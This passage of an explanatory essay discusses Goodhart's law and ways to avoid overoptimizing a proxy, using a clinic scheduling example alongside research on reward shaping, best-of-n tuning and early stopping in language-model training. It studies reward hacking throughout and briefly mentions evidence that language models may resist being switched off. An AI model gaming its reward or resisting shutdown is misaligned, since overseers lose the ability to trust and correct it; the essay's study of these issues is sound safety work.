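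The cause of a fall also affects whether anyone can predict it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that under strong optimization a harmful fall is plausibly the default. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast is a partial counterexample, but it depended on gold scores from weaker optimization, and nobody has a gold model outside the laboratory. If the cause is an attribute that becomes more valuable as it runs out, its marginal value rises before the peak, which warns anyone who measures it. Heavy-tailed error gives no such warning, because the damaging errors are rare and may be missing from any sample small enough for people to check.

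## Ways to stop near the peak or avoid the fall

If the clinic's manager knew what every activity was worth at every level, the nurses could choose the best split of their time without a bonus. Each method for avoiding the fall in true utility requires only part of that knowledge, or some control over how fast and how far the optimization goes.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that can raise the proxy only in ways that leave every omitted attribute at its starting level. When the omitted attributes stay at those levels, the proxy assigns the attributes it counts the same value as true utility does. The proxy and true utility are therefore equal in every state the robot can reach (Proposition 2), so raising the proxy also raises true utility. This holds whether or not marginal utility diminishes.

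The gain from a rule against cutting calls depends mostly on how much idle time the nurses have. In the linear clinic, where eight of the twenty nurse hours are idle and calls are worth more than appointments, the rule would end the process just as the idle hours ran out, which is where true utility peaks. In the logarithmic clinic, which has no idle time, the rule would prevent the nurses from adding any appointments, so the clinic would avoid the fall but miss the whole gain of 0.45.

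The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows which attributes were omitted. Some researchers have tried restricting an AI system's overall effect on the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain difficult. A general restriction also discourages changes that people want, such as the extra appointments.

### Changing the proxy along the way

People can also intervene at regular intervals. In this version of the model, the human looks at what has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Intervening isn't enough by itself, because a wasteful robot could do great damage before the first check. A human who wants to guard against the worst case does best to switch the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

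Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore return to the efficient robot, which improves true utility near its starting state if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes (Theorem 3). In Proposition 4, the human repeats this step, putting whichever attributes are now most sensitive into the proxy at each check. True utility rises from each check to the next as long as the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region between checks.

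How slow the process must be depends on its distance from the peak. In the logarithmic clinic, if the process starts at x hours of appointments, utility returns to its starting value at 10 − x hours. If the nurses move half an hour a week to appointments, a manager who starts at two hours can wait almost twelve weeks and still find the clinic better off than at the start. The limit falls to four weeks if the manager starts at four hours, and to one week at 4.75 hours. The manager must therefore check more often as the clinic approaches its peak, or slow the nurses down.

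If the proxy can include J attributes, the guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. For the clinic with two activities, this happens at the peak. With more activities, the process can stall before the peak. Suppose the clinic has logarithmic utility in three activities and initially divides twelve nurse hours into two for appointments, three for calls and seven for training. The bonus can count only one activity, so it first counts appointments, the scarcest.

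If the nurses take the extra time for appointments from training, appointments and calls become equal at three hours each, and true utility rises from 3.74 to 3.99. If they take it from calls, the two become equal at 2.5 hours each, and true utility rises only to 3.78. The best split, four hours of each activity, gives 4.16. But once appointments and calls are equally scarce, a bonus for either might lead the nurses to take time from the other.

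### Pairing the most and least sensitive attributes

Proposition 5 combines the two approaches. At each check, the human gives the robot a proxy that contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. In the clinic with three activities, the bonus would count the logarithms of the hours spent on two of them, and the nurses would move time between those two until the hours were equal.

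| Activities in the bonus | Appointments | Calls | Training | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.738 |
| Appointments and training | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.107 |
| Appointments and calls | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.148 |
| Calls and training | 3.75 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.156 |
| Appointments and training | 3.94 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 4.158 |

The first exchange brings almost 90 per cent of the possible gain, and later ones bring the clinic as close to four hours each as the manager likes. Because the third activity stays fixed, the bonus rises and falls with true utility, so the nurses can't overshoot.

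In the general proof, true utility rises at every step and cannot exceed its maximum, so it must converge. It can settle only where all resources are in use and all sensitivities are equal, since otherwise adjusting some pair would still raise it. Such a state is the best one if true utility is concave and the cost function is convex, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume. In the clinic with increasing returns, where U = x² + y², the sensitivities are equal at the even split, which is the worst split. If the clinic started there, the method would leave it there.

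Neth objects that these methods require people to measure what the proxy was supposed to save them from measuring. Any attribute might become the most or least sensitive one, so people must be able to measure all of them. They also can't find the sensitivities without measuring true utility. If they can do this, he sees little reason to use a proxy. He also doubts that anyone can hold an attribute fixed without being able to measure it.

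The objection is weaker when attributes are hard but not impossible to measure. The clinic's manager needs the comparison only at each check, and patients may be able to tell which activity they are most short of. But a ranking isn't enough, because the bonus must also trade off the two chosen activities at the right rate. And people can't include an attribute in a pair or protect it if they haven't thought of it.

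### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can and optimize it until true utility starts to fall. Then they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They don't have to measure every attribute or know how good the world is, but they must be able to tell whether it is getting better or worse. (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related form of early stopping.)

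The rule doesn't guarantee that people will reach the best state, but it lets them avoid the long decline that would follow if they carried on. If true utility falls from the first step, they end up slightly below where they started.

Delayed reports weaken this protection. Suppose the logarithmic clinic's nurses move one hour a month from calls to appointments, and the manager receives accurate reports of true utility two months late. True utility first falls when appointments go from five hours to six. By the time the manager learns of it, the nurses have reached eight hours and the clinic has lost its entire gain. If they moved half an hour a month, they would have reached only 6.5 hours, and the clinic would have lost about a fifth of its gain. Real reports also contain errors, and true utility changes little near its peak, so the manager would probably notice the fall even later.

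Neth points out that true utility can also change for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A flu epidemic might lead the manager to withdraw a bonus that was helping, and a new vaccine might hide the damage from a harmful bonus. The manager could compare the clinic with similar clinics that pay no bonus. Such a comparison would be harder for an AI system that people everywhere started using at once.

Finally, people have to be able to stop. Public bodies may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though he says it's unclear how much of it is role-play. He still thinks that making sure an AI can be switched off is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every state. Stopping also doesn't undo the damage, so a clinic that has overshot to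 eight hours of appointments still needs to send its nurses back to the phones.

### Tuning best-of-n selection

In best-of-n sampling, the strength of optimization depends on one number, so avoiding the fall is a matter of choosing n. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile u, and solves

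∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The left side is the slope of expected true reward as n increases, so the solution is the turning point.

For example, let r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then follows the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the 100th. The expected true reward of the best of n responses is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at n = 10.

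| Samples n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The algorithm also tunes *soft best-of-n*, which chooses randomly among the n responses but favours those with higher proxy scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favours them. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses, so favouring high proxy scores a little more no longer raises the average true reward.

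In experiments with trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues reached the peak and avoided the decline by choosing n or λ well. They also note that people who have preference data but no true scores can still find a good setting by trial and error.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. But if the judge's scores don't reflect an attribute, n will be tuned without regard to it. The sample also has to be large, because in the example only about five of every hundred scored responses would be in the range where true reward collapses.

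The equation can also have several solutions. For r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the earlier counterexample to the claim that true reward turns only once, the solutions include a peak near n = 4 and a low point near n = 26. Anyone using the method should therefore also calculate the expected true reward for a range of n.

### Goldilocks' law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a proxy containing very little information about true reward can still be useful if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. This holds even if nobody can measure true reward during optimization.

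Their baseline is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy does much worse than the baseline unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about true reward. Under Goldilocks' law, for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with no more information than that beats the baseline at some level of optimization pressure.

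The agent starts with an even mixture of the policies that look best without any information. It then chooses a new mixture that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting mixture)

where λ is the optimization pressure and the divergence is Kullback-Leibler. The solution multiplies each policy's probability by e raised to λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For small λ, true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward in the starting mixture. A proxy with even a slight positive covariance therefore does some good at first. The law's only special condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, since otherwise there would be nothing to choose between.

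Suppose there are a thousand such policies. For 999 of them, the proxy reward equals the true reward, and these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last policy has a proxy reward of 1.1 and a true reward of −1. Average true reward is 0.50 with no optimization. It rises to 0.85 at λ = 10, falls to 0.70 at λ = 20 and is about −0.4 at λ = 40. Weak optimization mostly shifts probability from poor policies to good ones, while strong optimization puts most of the probability on the last policy.

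The law gives no method for finding the right proxy or the right pressure, and the improvement it implies may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues note that, in practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by ending training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest studying agents that keep learning what people want while they work. Neither the law nor the rise and fall in the example depends on diminishing marginal utility.

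### An agent that is unsure what matters

An objective can also include diminishing returns directly. In the version of Armstrong's robot that keeps going back to both squares, a visit to a square already visited n times is worth 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1. These returns diminish very slowly, but they still stop the robot from settling on one square, whatever positive probabilities it gives the two reward functions.

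Suppose an AI system schedules the clinic nurses' ten hours on the assumption that only one of the two activities matters, with probability p that it is appointments and 1 − p that it is calls. If the value of that activity is linear in hours, the system gives all ten hours to the more probable one, even at p = 0.501. If the value is logarithmic, the system maximizes p ln x + (1 − p) ln y, so it schedules 10p hours of appointments and spends the rest on calls. At p = 0.501, that is 5.01 hours of appointments and 4.99 of calls. At p = 0.99, calls still get six minutes.

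Such an agent needs a reasonable estimate of how fast returns diminish. Suppose it considers two candidates for true utility equally likely, x and ln y, where x is the hours of appointments and y is the hours of calls. It schedules nine hours of appointments and one of calls, because returns to appointments don't diminish under the linear candidate. The result also depends on the units of the two candidates. If the second were 5 ln y, the agent would schedule five hours of each activity.

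The agent also has to consider the right possibilities, because it gives no time to an activity that it assigns zero probability or has never heard of.

### Flattening the reward

Developers of language models have tried something similar with learned rewards. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, so the difference between two scores gives the log odds that people prefer one response to the other. Few readers would notice if a response improved from a 99 per cent to a 99.9 per cent chance of beating some reference response, but on this scale that adds as many points as improving from 50 to 91 per cent.

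Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the score with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. If r is the score and r₀ the reference's score, the new reward is

ln σ(r − r₀)

where σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This reward is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens quickly above it. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses. In training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a raw score can make the 99.9 per cent response ten times more likely relative to the 99 per cent one. The transformed score makes it only 1.01 times more likely.

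The transformation also makes it harder for a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores add up to the same total. With transformed scores, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the judgements of the two qualities as independent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every penalty strength, as judged by a separate model.

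Flattening a single score doesn't change which response ranks highest, so the improvement must come from something else, such as the penalty. Suppose the clinic's nurses dislike change, and weigh their bonus against a penalty of 0.05(x − 2)² for moving from two to x hours of appointments. A bonus of x/2 would lead them to seven hours. A bonus of ln x has the same slope at the start, but its slope soon falls below the penalty's, so they would stop at 4.3 hours. True utility is 3.20 there, compared with 3.04 at seven hours and 3.22 at the peak. Without the penalty, both bonuses would lead the nurses to give up calls entirely.

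Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several reward shapes in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) by training a 2-billion-parameter language model. Their own method, Preference as Reward, uses the probability σ(r − r₀) itself, which lies between 0 and 1. They measured how often another model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, correcting for length, and reported scores on a conversation benchmark.

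| Reward in training | Shape | Win rate (%) | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | straight line | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped near its running average | straight line with flat ends | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| ln σ(r − r₀) | concave, no lower limit | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by its running range | straight line | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| σ(r − r₀) | S-shaped, from 0 to 1 | 70.8 | 5.06 |

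These results are only weak evidence that diminishing returns themselves help. The rescaled straight line did almost as well as the best method, while the concave logarithm won slightly less than half of its comparisons with the starting model. The size of the reward seems to have mattered more than its curvature. Fu and colleagues similarly propose that very large rewards destabilize the *critic*, a network that predicts future rewards during training. Their method helped less with a training algorithm that has no critic, which fits this explanation.

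The S-shape has another drawback when responses are scored on several qualities. Three points below the reference, σ(r − r₀) has a slope of only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for ln σ(r − r₀). A model trained on σ(r − r₀) therefore gains little reward from improving a quality on which its response scores very low.

Fu and colleagues also found that their method made early stopping easier. The model's win rate was still high around the time its training reward levelled off, so developers could stop then without measuring true quality. But a reward that omits an attribute may not level off near the peak of true utility.

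A strict cap is simpler. If the clinic paid no bonus for appointment time beyond five hours, the nurses would have no reason to cut calls further. Theorem 1's result that omitted attributes end at their floors wouldn't apply, because the theorem requires a proxy that always increases. But the manager would have to know that the peak was at five hours. A cap also removes distinctions that matter. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that in tests on language models, capping reduced reward hacking but treated the best responses the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes gave worse results than the uncapped reward.

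All of these transformations change only how strongly the optimizer pursues the attributes in the objective. The nurses who dislike change stop at 4.3 hours of appointments no matter how much calls are worth. If calls counted five times as much as appointments, the peak would be at 1.7 hours, and the same logarithmic bonus would lower true utility from its starting value of 11.09 to 10.15.

A logarithm protects an attribute only if the objective includes it. In the clinic with three activities, nurses who maximize a bonus equal to the sum of all three logarithms spend four hours on each, because the last minutes of any activity are too valuable to give up. If the bonus leaves out training, they spend six hours on appointments, six on calls and none on training. Diminishing returns still keep appointments and calls in balance, but they give the nurses no reason to spend time on training.
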